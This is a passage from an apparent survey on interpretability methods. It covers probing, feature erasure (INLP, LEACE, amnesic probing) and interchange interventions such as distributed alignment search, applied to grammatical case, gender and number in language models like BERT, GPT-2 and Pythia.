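Researchers could use the same Georgian sentences to look inside a model. In the present tense, every subject is nominative and every object dative, so a probe trained on present-tense sentences could learn either case or role. In the perfect ("has built"), the subject is dative and the object nominative. The probe has learned case if it groups the dative subject *mamas*, "father", with the dative objects from its training, and role if it groups *mamas* with the nominative subjects.

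A probe that detects only the ending *-s* would also appear to have learned case, so the noun should be masked in both training and testing. The model must also be good enough at Georgian for the result to be informative. The best candidate of the five bidirectional models is HPLT-BERT, which was trained only on Georgian. It got 70% of dative objects and 74% of dative subjects right.

German allows a test in which role stays the same and only case changes. Most German verbs take an accusative object, but some require the dative, and several of these have a near-synonym that takes the accusative. Personal names usually have no article and no ending for either case:

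| Dative object | Accusative object | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Maria hilft Peter* | *Maria unterstützt Peter* | helps, supports |
| *Maria gratuliert Peter* | *Maria beglückwünscht Peter* | congratulates |
| *Maria begegnet Peter* | *Maria trifft Peter* | meets |

*Peter* is an animate object, has the same form and follows the verb in all six sentences. Only the verb determines the case. A probe trained on these sentences could memorise the verbs, so it should be trained on prepositions instead, with datives such as *mit Peter* ("with Peter") and accusatives such as *für Peter* ("for Peter"). If the probe then labels the objects of the verbs correctly, the model must encode something that datives after prepositions and datives after verbs have in common. If the probe fails, the model may not have learned which case the verbs require. One could check this by testing whether the model gives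 *dem* a higher probability than *den* after *Maria hilft*.

Icelandic allows the reverse test because some of its subjects are not nominative. The verb *vantar* ("lacks") takes an accusative subject, according to *Features as Resources in R-LFG*. So does *dreyma* ("to dream"), which *Killing Two Flies with One Stone* (2024) used to test translation systems. A probe for case should group these subjects with ordinary accusative objects, while a probe for role should group them with nominative subjects. Hindi has similar verbs, whose subjects experience something and take the marker *ko*, according to *Hindi-Urdu Adposition and Case Supersenses v1.0* (2021).

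The verb *virðist* ("seems") would make the Icelandic test harder. Its subject is normally nominative, but when a verb like *vantar* depends on it, the subject takes the case that the dependent verb requires. A model then has to connect the subject's case to a verb further away.

Icelandic speakers don't always agree on these cases. *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023) reports that many use the dative where the standard language requires another case, for example *Páli langar* instead of *Pál langar* ("Páll wants"). A model trained on both versions could encode either case, so the test should use verbs for which speakers agree on the case.

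## Removing a feature to see whether the model needs it

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that a feature is decodable. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers can remove it from the hidden states partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run. If BERT then gives *The boy go* a higher probability than *The boy goes*, it probably used number to choose the verb. This method is called erasure, and it is hard to remove the whole feature and nothing else.

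### Subtracting the probe's direction

The simplest erasure subtracts the part of a hidden state h that lies along the probe's list of weights w, just as Xiao and Li subtracted their gender directions:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

With two labels, the probe then gives every word the same score.

The score for the invented German nouns in the earlier sections was h₂ − h₁, so w = (−1, 1) and w · w = 2. For *Löffel* ("spoon"), at (4, 3), h · w is −1, so the formula adds half of w to give (3.5, 3.5). The last column is for LEACE, a method explained below.

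| | Gender | Original | Probe's direction removed | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löffel (spoon) | masculine | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (3.4, 3.9) |
| Tisch (table) | masculine | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.6, 1.6) |
| Gabel (fork) | feminine | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.4, 1.4) |
| Lampe (lamp) | feminine | (3, 5) | (4, 4) | (3.6, 4.1) |
| Masculine average | | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.75) |
| Feminine average | | (2, 3.5) | (2.75, 2.75) | (2.5, 2.75) |

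The old probe now gives all four nouns a probability of 0.5. But the two averages still differ a little, so a new probe could learn something about gender.

### Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE

The obvious fix is to train that new probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until no new probe beats guessing. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) called this iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. Each round finds a direction at right angles to the earlier ones and, with two labels, removes one dimension. In the noun example, a second round would move every noun to (0, 0), which removes gender along with everything else.

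The main test in "Null It Out" concerned gender stereotypes rather than grammar. The paper used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove the difference between words with male and female associations from English word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP only removes information that a linear classifier can use.

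In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) showed how to remove a feature in one step. They proved that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess if and only if every label has the same average hidden state. With the loss functions normally used to train probes, a probe's average loss on the feminine nouns is never lower than its loss at their average hidden state. If the masculine nouns have the same average, the probe would have to give that point two different labels to beat a constant guess, which it can't do.

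For two labels, their formula comes to

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · Σ⁻¹δ / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)) δ

where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ records how the dimensions vary together. Many edits would make the averages equal. This one changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance.

LEACE removes only one direction for two labels, while INLP often needs to remove dozens. The choice of direction explains much of the difference. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the direction between the two labels' average vectors hid the label from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed other relations between words less.

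LEACE also leaves non-linear information behind. In the last column of the table, the four nouns lie on a straight line with the feminine nouns at the two ends, so a small network could still classify all of them correctly. The masculine and feminine averages are only equal over the whole dataset, so the two genders could still differ on average among accusatives, for example, if an opposite difference among datives cancels it out.

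### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to measure how much BERT needs a property. They removed the property from the top layer and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the first experiment the word itself was visible, and BERT got about 94% right before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The accuracies are in percent:

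| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
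| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identify phrase boundaries much more accurately than always choosing the more common label, which would score only about 59%. But removing the boundary information did not harm BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers and no longer needs it in the top layer.

They conclude that probe accuracy doesn't predict how much a property matters to the model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.085, where 0 means no relation. But that figure comes from only six properties, and with so few, a correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to be statistically significant. The phrase boundaries are more convincing evidence, because their probe score is high but removing them clearly has no effect.

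The first row can't be interpreted without the random control, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins its predictions. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words masked, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions each left BERT predicting 4.67% of words correctly. They count grammatical relations among the properties that matter for word prediction, but this experiment is weak evidence for that, and the evidence for parts of speech is much stronger.

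A second control gave the true label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output step. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the missing label was enough to explain the damage. With grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, which means INLP had also removed other information.

The damage also varied by type of word. When the words were masked, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners, which include articles, from 82.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. This makes articles a promising place to look for the effects of removing grammatical information, although none of the six properties was gender, number or case.

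Which layer seems to matter most depends on the erasure method. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with the words visible, intervening on one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the part of speech, and did the most harm at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, did little harm before layer 8, and did the most at layer 11. The LEACE result is easier to trust because LEACE removed far fewer dimensions.

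They also used LEACE on every layer of several left-to-right models at once. LLaMA 7B normally needs 0.69 bits to encode each byte of text. Removing part-of-speech information raised this to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 6.9B, removing part-of-speech information raised the figure from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 needed by a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than that predictor, so some of the loss probably comes from disrupting the later layers.

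### Where BERT stores and uses number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) applied amnesic probing to English subject-verb agreement. They took sentences from Wikipedia, masked the verb, and checked whether BERT preferred the correct form, such as *goes* in *The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies*. A model can't do this reliably without information about number, so the task is a better test than general word prediction.

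They first trained linear probes on nouns, visible verbs, masked verbs, and a mixture of nouns and verbs. The probes decoded number almost perfectly from nouns and visible verbs at every layer. Number could not be decoded from masked verbs in the embedding layer, because the mask is the same for every verb. It became decodable over the first seven layers as information arrived from the rest of the sentence.

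The probes for nouns and verbs rely on different directions, which are roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly at right angles in later layers. In the lower layers, a probe trained on verbs systematically predicted the wrong number for nouns. Lasri and colleagues suggest that this is because some singular nouns, such as *hit*, are also plural verbs. The ending *-s* may contribute too, since it marks plural nouns but singular verbs.

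Next, they used INLP to remove number at one layer, either from the subject noun or from the masked verb. This is how far agreement accuracy fell, in percentage points:

| Layer | Directions removed from noun | Fall in accuracy | Directions removed from masked verb | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 51 | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 33 | 27 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
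| 4 | 22 | 28 | 30 | 1 |
| 5 | 37 | 29 | 17 | 0 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions reduced performance by at most 6 points in the embedding layer and 1 point in the layers above. The noun's number therefore matters up to about layer 8. From layer 9, the masked verb's own number matters, and the noun is no longer necessary because the verb position already contains the information required.

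Lasri and colleagues also removed the verb directions from the noun and the noun directions from the masked verb. Neither change hurt performance, so BERT evidently doesn't use one linear "plural" feature for both. This counts against the simplest version of an abstract number category. The mixed probe predicted number perfectly from masked verbs, yet removing its directions there had little effect on agreement.

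The paper traces how information travels from noun to verb by blocking attention. Blocking it in a single layer made almost no difference. When the masked verb could not attend to the noun over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points at most. When no token could attend to the noun, accuracy fell by up to 40 points, with the largest effect from blocking layers 2 to 8. Most of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words. The paper places the transfer between layers 3 and 8 but concedes that the exact layers are hard to identify.

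The experiment is good evidence that BERT uses number for English agreement. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) adds some support from left-to-right models, reporting that removing plural features from subjects leads to singular verbs. It is less certain that INLP removed only number. Damage to whatever marks the noun as the subject would also lower agreement accuracy, and the random-direction control does little to rule this out, because random directions would rarely hit such a feature. The swapped directions are a stronger control because they come from trained probes and still did no harm.

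### Harm without use

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed how erasure can harm a model that never used the feature. Their proof starts from a favourable case, in which a concept has its own dimensions and a probe could classify perfectly using only those. The trained probe can still give weight to a correlated feature if that feature helps separate the examples closest to the boundary. INLP then removes a mixture of the concept and the correlated feature, and later rounds can't undo the damage. Enough rounds can reduce every hidden state to zero.

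The previous section's invented model, with its role probe 2r + a, illustrates the problem. These pairs give each noun's role and animacy before and after removing the probe's direction, (2, 1):

- an animate subject moves from (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.4)
- an animate object moves from (−1, 1) to (−0.6, 1.2)

Both nouns had an animacy of 1 before the removal, but afterwards the subject has 0.4 and the object has 1.2. A model that used only animacy would change its predictions, and a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had used role.

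Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments on sentiment, contradiction between sentences, mentions in tweets, and artificial data. The more strongly the concept was correlated with the task, the more useful information INLP removed, until the classifier performed at chance. These tasks don't involve grammar, but grammatical features are correlated too. LEACE has the same problem. If most subjects in the data are animate, the average subject differs from the average object in animacy, so using LEACE to erase role also removes that difference. Balancing animacy across roles before fitting the erasure would help.

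No one can balance every correlated feature. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) say they think it is often impossible to ensure that removing a feature changes only the property under study. Instead, they changed gender and number in the sentences themselves.

### Use without harm

If removing a feature doesn't hurt the model's performance, the model may have had another copy. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a model stores a feature y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe and the model itself can still read y from the second number.

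Jiang tested this on small transformers and other small models, using three artificial tasks: tracking whether a count is odd or even, combining permutations, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing the probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the altered hidden states. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every combination of task and model he checked, in one case reaching 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before the removal.

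On the first two tasks, removing that one direction reduced the models' lead over guessing by at most 4.9%. Repeated removal with INLP reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by no more than 3.9%. The small effect of removing one direction was therefore not good evidence that the models didn't use the information. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced a transformer's lead by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still read the answer perfectly. The size of the effect doesn't show whether a model needs a feature if the feature is still there after the removal.

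These tasks aren't grammatical, but the warning very likely applies to grammar. INLP had to remove between 17 and 70 directions to erase number from BERT's noun representations, so removing one probe's direction would probably have left much of the number information in place. The difference of averages is a better choice for removing a single direction. In Jiang's example it points along (1, 1), and removing it deletes both copies.

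However, editing one word's hidden state cannot delete copies of the feature in other words. In a German sentence with *die Gabel*, for example, erasing gender from the noun's hidden state would leave the article's unchanged. In BERT, number is almost fully decodable at masked verbs by the middle layers, yet removing it there at any layer between the embedding layer and layer 9 lowers performance by at most 1 point. The later layers can evidently restore it from the noun and the other words. Elazar and colleagues found something similar for parts of speech. When they removed this information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

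Training a new probe after the removal is an easy check, but even if that probe fails, the model may still use the feature. In one of Jiang's runs, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing scores 50%, yet the model still solved the task well, possibly by using a non-linear copy. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also warn that unchanged performance doesn't prove a feature is unused, since the model may have redundant copies or another way to reach the answer.

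### Removing too little or too much

It is hard to change one property completely without affecting others. Canby and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared leading methods by how completely they change the target property and how little they affect others. Every method they tested had a tradeoff between the two. Non-linear methods were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers, but not in later layers.

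They also found that changing a property to a different value is more complete and more reliable than removing it, even when the two methods are otherwise nearly identical. For number, one plausible reason is that almost every English noun in a sentence is either singular or plural. A hidden state with neither value is unlike any that occurred in training, so the model's output may change more because the state is unusual than because number is missing. An interchange intervention replaces part of a singular sentence's hidden state with the same part from a plural one. The new value is one that occurred in training, and researchers can make a more specific prediction, that the verb should become plural.

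## Swapping a feature between sentences

After erasing number, researchers can only predict that the model will do worse at choosing between *is* and *are*, and almost any damage would have that effect. A swap predicts a particular error. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of methods for changing features inside language models, used pairs of sentence beginnings such as these:

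- *The author near the senators* (next word: *is*)
- *The authors near the senators* (next word: *are*)

In an interchange intervention, the model runs on the beginning of one sentence, called the base, with part of its hidden state replaced by the same part from a run on another, called the source. Suppose the base is *the author* and the source has a plural subject. If the replaced part encodes number and the model uses it, the model should now prefer *are* to *is*. Random damage would rarely cause this particular error, and would hardly ever also cause the opposite error when the base and source are swapped.

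German gender allows an even more specific prediction. Putting feminine gender into *mit ___ Löffel* ("with the spoon") should change *dem* to the feminine dative *der*, not to *die*.

### One neuron at a time

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment on English subject-verb agreement. They tested several sizes of GPT-2, a left-to-right transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, as well as two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They built their sentences from templates with six structures, ranging from *The athlete confuses* to *The farmer that the parents love confuses*.

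They first changed the subject in the sentence itself. Suppose a model prefers the correct verb form by 40 to 1, whether the subject is singular or plural. Changing *athlete* to *athletes* then raises the ratio of *confuse* to *confuses* from 1/40 to 40, a 1,600-fold increase. They subtract 1 and call the result, 1,599, the total effect. For GPT-2, the total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. With random weights, it was close to zero.

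Then they left the sentence unchanged and set a single neuron, meaning one number inside the model, to the value it would have had with the other subject. They did this for every neuron and examined the 5% with the largest effects in each layer. When the verb directly followed the subject, these effects grew steadily towards GPT-2's top layers. When anything separated the subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL had the same two patterns, whereas XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, had only one.

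Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. Both could still use the same number feature, since a left-to-right model has to carry the subject's number forward only when other words come between the subject and the verb. The most important neurons overlapped more between structures with similar syntax, which is some evidence of sharing. This pattern was clearest in layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers. But the researchers chose that layer because its overlaps best matched the similarities they expected, so a typical layer would match less well.

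Swapping single neurons can also miss a feature that is spread over many of them. Attention heads, the units that compute attention in each layer, gave no consistent results in this study. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the extent to which different constructions share attention heads is still largely unexplored.

### Editing real sentences

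Template sentences all look alike, so Amini and colleagues edited sentences from two Spanish treebanks instead. Here is their example, "The talented programmer wrote the code", with a man and then a woman as the programmer:

- *El programador talentoso escribió el código.*
- *La programadora talentosa escribió el código.*

Their program changes the noun, then follows the grammatical links in the treebank to correct the words that agree with it. The second *el* stays the same because it belongs to *código*. The program doesn't adapt the rest of the sentence to the new noun's meaning, so "The woman gave birth to 6 babies" becomes "The man gave birth to 6 babies". Such sentences are useful because they break the usual link between gender and context. A native speaker checked 100 edited sentences and found only 73 correct.

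Each pair goes through the model, and the average difference between the noun's two hidden states measures the effect of gender:

average change = (1/N) Σ (h_masculine − h_feminine)

Subtracting the average representation of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns, without editing any sentences, would include every other difference between the sentences, such as their topics. The average change from edited pairs was very similar in the two treebanks, while the unedited difference varied more between them. But the change estimated from 2,740 pairs of template sentences pointed in quite a different direction. Directions found with templates, including those from CausalGym and from Finlayson and colleagues, may therefore not describe ordinary text well.

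#### How many directions carry gender and number

The models were multilingual BERT, multilingual RoBERTa, and a small Spanish GPT-2. To see how many directions the changes occupied, Amini and colleagues subtracted what the two versions of each noun had in common and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In BERT and RoBERTa, the first direction accounted for close to 20% of the variation caused by gender or number. In GPT-2, the first one or two accounted for more than half. The first direction was almost identical to the average change, and it alone separated most of 20 sample pairs.

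They describe this as a small number of directions, which fits GPT-2 better than BERT and RoBERTa, where about 80% of the variation lies outside the first direction. Some of that variation may be specific to individual words, since *programador* and *programadora* can split into different subwords. The 80% figure also agrees with the erasure experiments on BERT, where removing number from nouns took dozens of directions.

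The directions also differed between types of word. The average changes for nouns and their adjectives had a similarity of 0.86 for gender and 0.88 for number, where 1 means the same direction. For nouns and their articles, the similarities were only 0.58 and 0.59. Part of the change in a hidden state therefore depends on the type of word, so a single gender vector for the whole sentence is unlikely.

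#### What happened to predictions

In RoBERTa, they masked the noun, its article or an adjective and compared the predicted probabilities before and after editing the rest of the sentence. Next, they added the average change to the original hidden state at the mask, to see whether this would reproduce the effect of a real edit. The table gives the distance between the probabilities for the edited sentence and those from the original hidden state, without and with this addition:

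| Masked word | Gender, nothing added | Gender, average change added | Number, nothing added | Number, average change added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 4.85 | 0.67 | 6.93 | 2.05 |
| Adjective | 2.29 | 0.90 | 5.63 | 2.50 |
| Noun | 3.75 | 1.53 | 5.50 | 2.41 |

The paper calls the distance a Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that measure can't exceed 1 in its usual units, so the reported values are only meaningful relative to each other. Adding one fixed vector removed between 56% and 86% of the distance. The effect was largest for the gender of articles, probably because Spanish articles change with gender while many adjectives, such as *inteligente*, don't.

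For number, the simple difference between unedited singular and plural nouns did slightly better than the average change from edited pairs. The experiment changes only the hidden state from which the model computes its probabilities, so it doesn't show how earlier layers use gender or number.

Edited sentences are useful for testing probes. Amini and colleagues trained probes to predict a noun's gender from the hidden state that summarises the whole sentence. Accuracy was above 90% on the original sentences but only around 60% when the test set included edited ones. Guessing would score about 50%. Most of the probes' success evidently came from the subject matter of the sentences, and using different nouns for training and testing would not have revealed this.

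### Why a bridge has no feminine counterpart

The gender experiments used only nouns for people and other living things. *Puente* ("bridge") is masculine, and Spanish has no feminine noun that differs from it only in gender. Replacing *el puente* with *la torre* ("the tower") changes the gender, but also the meaning, the spelling and how common the word is. Measuring the effect of gender on a noun requires each gender to have some chance of occurring with that noun. Statisticians call this condition positivity, and *puente* does not meet it.

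Number doesn't have this problem, since nearly every noun for a countable thing has a plural. Outside the test set, Amini and colleagues had 34,428 nouns for number and 1,770 for gender, 81% of which were masculine.

Changing *programador* to *programadora* also changes the person's sex, replaces *el* with *la* and adds the ending *-a*. Any of these changes could cause the effect, so the experiment is much better evidence about number than about grammatical gender as a category. It can't show whether the same vector would make the model treat a masculine noun like *puente* ("bridge") as feminine.

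A swap inside the model doesn't require a feminine word for "bridge". In principle, researchers could replace only the gender part of the hidden state for *puente* with the gender part from *torre*, but they would first have to find that part.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to learn it, called distributed alignment search. The method is "distributed" because it looks for a direction that can run through many neurons at once. In its simplest form, the direction is a list of numbers a, scaled to length 1. If b is the hidden state for the base sentence and s the one for the source, the new hidden state is

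b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

The dot products b · a and s · a give the positions of the two hidden states along a. The formula moves b to the source's position along a and leaves the part of b perpendicular to a unchanged.

In the invented hidden states from earlier sections, the masculine *Löffel* is at b = (4, 3) and the feminine *Gabel* ("fork") is at s = (1, 2). Suppose the learned direction is a = (−0.6, 0.8).

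1. The base's position is b · a = −2.4 + 2.4 = 0.
2. The source's position is s · a = −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.
3. The difference is 1, so b′ = (4, 3) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 3.8).

The swap leaves the base at 5 along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 0.6), where the source is at 2. If that direction held the noun's meaning, the model would still be processing a spoon. Copying the entire hidden state of *Gabel* would have replaced the spoon with a fork.

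To find a, the researcher starts with a random direction and keeps the model frozen. The model runs on many base sentences with the swap in place, and training adjusts a to make the source's answer as probable as possible:

minimise −Σ log p(source's answer | b′)

Training a probe finds a direction that separates the labels, whether or not that direction affects the model's output. Distributed alignment search instead optimizes directly for a direction that changes the output. It can also learn several directions at once, which German gender might require because it has three values.

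#### Is it the feature or the word?

One test in the original paper gives reason for caution about abstract categories. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". They looked for a part of the hidden state that represents whether the first word, such as "taxi", implies the second, such as "car". Swapping this part between examples had the predicted effect 100% of the time.

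They then searched within that part and found that one portion identified the first word and another identified the second. Swapping just a word's identity had the predicted effect in 97% to 98% of cases. The part that had seemed to represent the relation was therefore a record of the two words. In a network trained to judge whether pairs of objects are equal, by contrast, the part that represented equality could not be divided into the objects' identities.

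The same could happen with gender. If the learned part of *Gabel*'s hidden state identifies the word "fork", later layers could use that to look up its gender, and the article would change as predicted. In the BERT model, this part covered 256 directions, and a single direction can hold much less information about which word is present. Even so, perfect results on the nouns used in training don't establish a shared category.

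### Learned directions and probes compared

Arora and colleagues compared distributed alignment search with ordinary probes and other ways of finding a direction, using 29 English tasks and models of nine sizes from the left-to-right Pythia family. They fitted each method on 200 sentence pairs, using each pair both ways round, to get one direction for each layer and position. They then applied the same swap formula for every method, so the methods differed only in the direction a.

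The effect of a swap is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds between the two answers. If the odds were 20 to 1 for *is* before the swap and 20 to 1 for *are* afterwards, they changed by a factor of 400 and the effect is 6.0. An effect of 0 means no change. Each published score is the average across layers of the largest effect at any position in each layer.

A method trained to change the output may be powerful enough to produce changes that have nothing to do with grammar. Arora and colleagues therefore borrowed a control task from probing. They kept the sentence pairs but replaced the answers with two arbitrary words, *dog* and *give*, and subtracted the effect on these words from the effect on the real answers. These are the results for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. "Learned" means distributed alignment search, and "averages" means the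 difference between the two groups' average hidden states.

| Task | Learned | Probe | Averages | Learned, minus control | Probe, minus control | Averages, minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The guard(s) behind the managers is/are* | 4.93 | 4.16 | 3.44 | 3.58 | 5.83 | 4.76 |
| *The guard(s) that hated the manager is/are* | 5.23 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 3.84 | 5.91 | 4.71 |
| *The guard(s) that the customers hated is/are* | 5.82 | 6.16 | 4.31 | 4.40 | 8.22 | 5.67 |
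| *John/Jane walked because he/she* | 4.18 | 3.58 | 1.37 | 3.15 | 4.08 | 1.99 |
| All 29 tasks | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Random directions had an effect of at most 0.01 on these four tasks, while the probe's direction had an effect of 4.16 in the first row, changing the odds by a factor of 64. This is good evidence that Pythia uses the number information a linear probe can read, at least for English agreement. The last task concerns names and pronouns, so the benchmark provides no evidence about the grammatical gender of nouns like *Gabel*.

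On the number tasks, distributed alignment search did only slightly better than the probe, or did worse. Its large lead across all 29 tasks comes mostly from other kinds of sentence. After the control, the probe did better on all four tasks in the table, and on average in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

The control isn't entirely neutral. Subtracting it raised the probe's scores, so the probe's swaps must have moved the odds between *dog* and *give* in the opposite direction from what counts as success in the control. For the number tasks, this may be because *give* is a verb form that fits plural subjects. But even before subtraction, the probe's scores are higher than the controlled scores for distributed alignment search on all four tasks, so this flaw doesn't explain the result.

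The benchmark's test sentences don't appear in the training set, but they use the same templates and can contain the same nouns. The scores therefore show that the model uses number, but not how well one direction works for other words. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to fifteen languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*.

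The high scores for distributed alignment search are suspicious for another reason. Over all 29 tasks, replacing the whole hidden state with the source's had an average effect of 4.20, less than half the effect of replacing one learned direction. This would be odd if the learned direction only transferred what the source sentence contained. Replacing the learned direction also had an effect at every stage of Pythia 1B's training, including the start, when the model had not learned any grammar.

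### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explained how a swap can have the predicted effect without touching the information that the model normally uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

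Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose 1 stands for singular and 3 for plural. The base is (1, 0, 1) and the source is (3, 0, 3). Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (2, 1, 1). The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, the same as for a plural input, but h₃, the value that normally carries the input, is still 1. The output changed because the swap used the difference in the disconnected value, h₁, to change the dormant one, h₂.

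They found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences that first mention Mary and John together and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is the name that has appeared only once, *Mary*. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 relies on information about which name came first, and that the small network inside layer 8 contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name order in that network. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where anything above 100% means that the model on average preferred the wrong one:

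| What they swapped | Small network in layer 8 | Hidden state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |
| Only the remaining part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the small network, swapping along the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, although swapping all of the small network's values slightly strengthened it. The two parts of the direction had little effect separately, as in the example with three values. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this network are disconnected, because it computes 3,072 values and then compresses them to 768. In the hidden state after the layer, however, the learned direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part.

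In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The example with three values supports their first point. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if the same network is described with rotated coordinates, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. The labels "disconnected" and "dormant" therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, at least in a network this simple. But the result in layer 8 would need an explanation under any definition, because swapping one direction there had a large effect, while swapping everything had almost none.

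The dispute matters less for grammatical features than it might seem. CausalGym swapped directions in hidden states, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely, and the probes in that comparison were not trained to change the output. On the number tasks, swapping the whole hidden state had about the same effect as swapping only the learned direction (for example, 4.56 against 4.93 for *The guard(s) behind the managers*). A hidden pathway is a much more serious possibility on tasks where swapping the learned direction has a much larger effect than swapping the whole state.

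### When the map can be anything

Distributed alignment search with a single direction is a special case of a method that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. An invertible function rearranges the hidden state into separate parts, one for each feature and one for everything irrelevant. The researcher swaps one part between sentences and then reverses the function. Most studies use a linear function, but the underlying theory doesn't require one.

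Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, and under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. For example, a function powerful enough to work out from the hidden state which sentence the model is processing could calculate the subject's number itself, replace it with the number of the source sentence's subject, and produce a hidden state that makes the model choose the required verb. The swap would succeed perfectly even if the model had no separate representation of number.

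An unrestricted function would make it impossible to tell an abstract category from a list of words. One algorithm might use a single feature "feminine" for all nouns, while another looks up the article for each noun separately, and both could match the same model perfectly.

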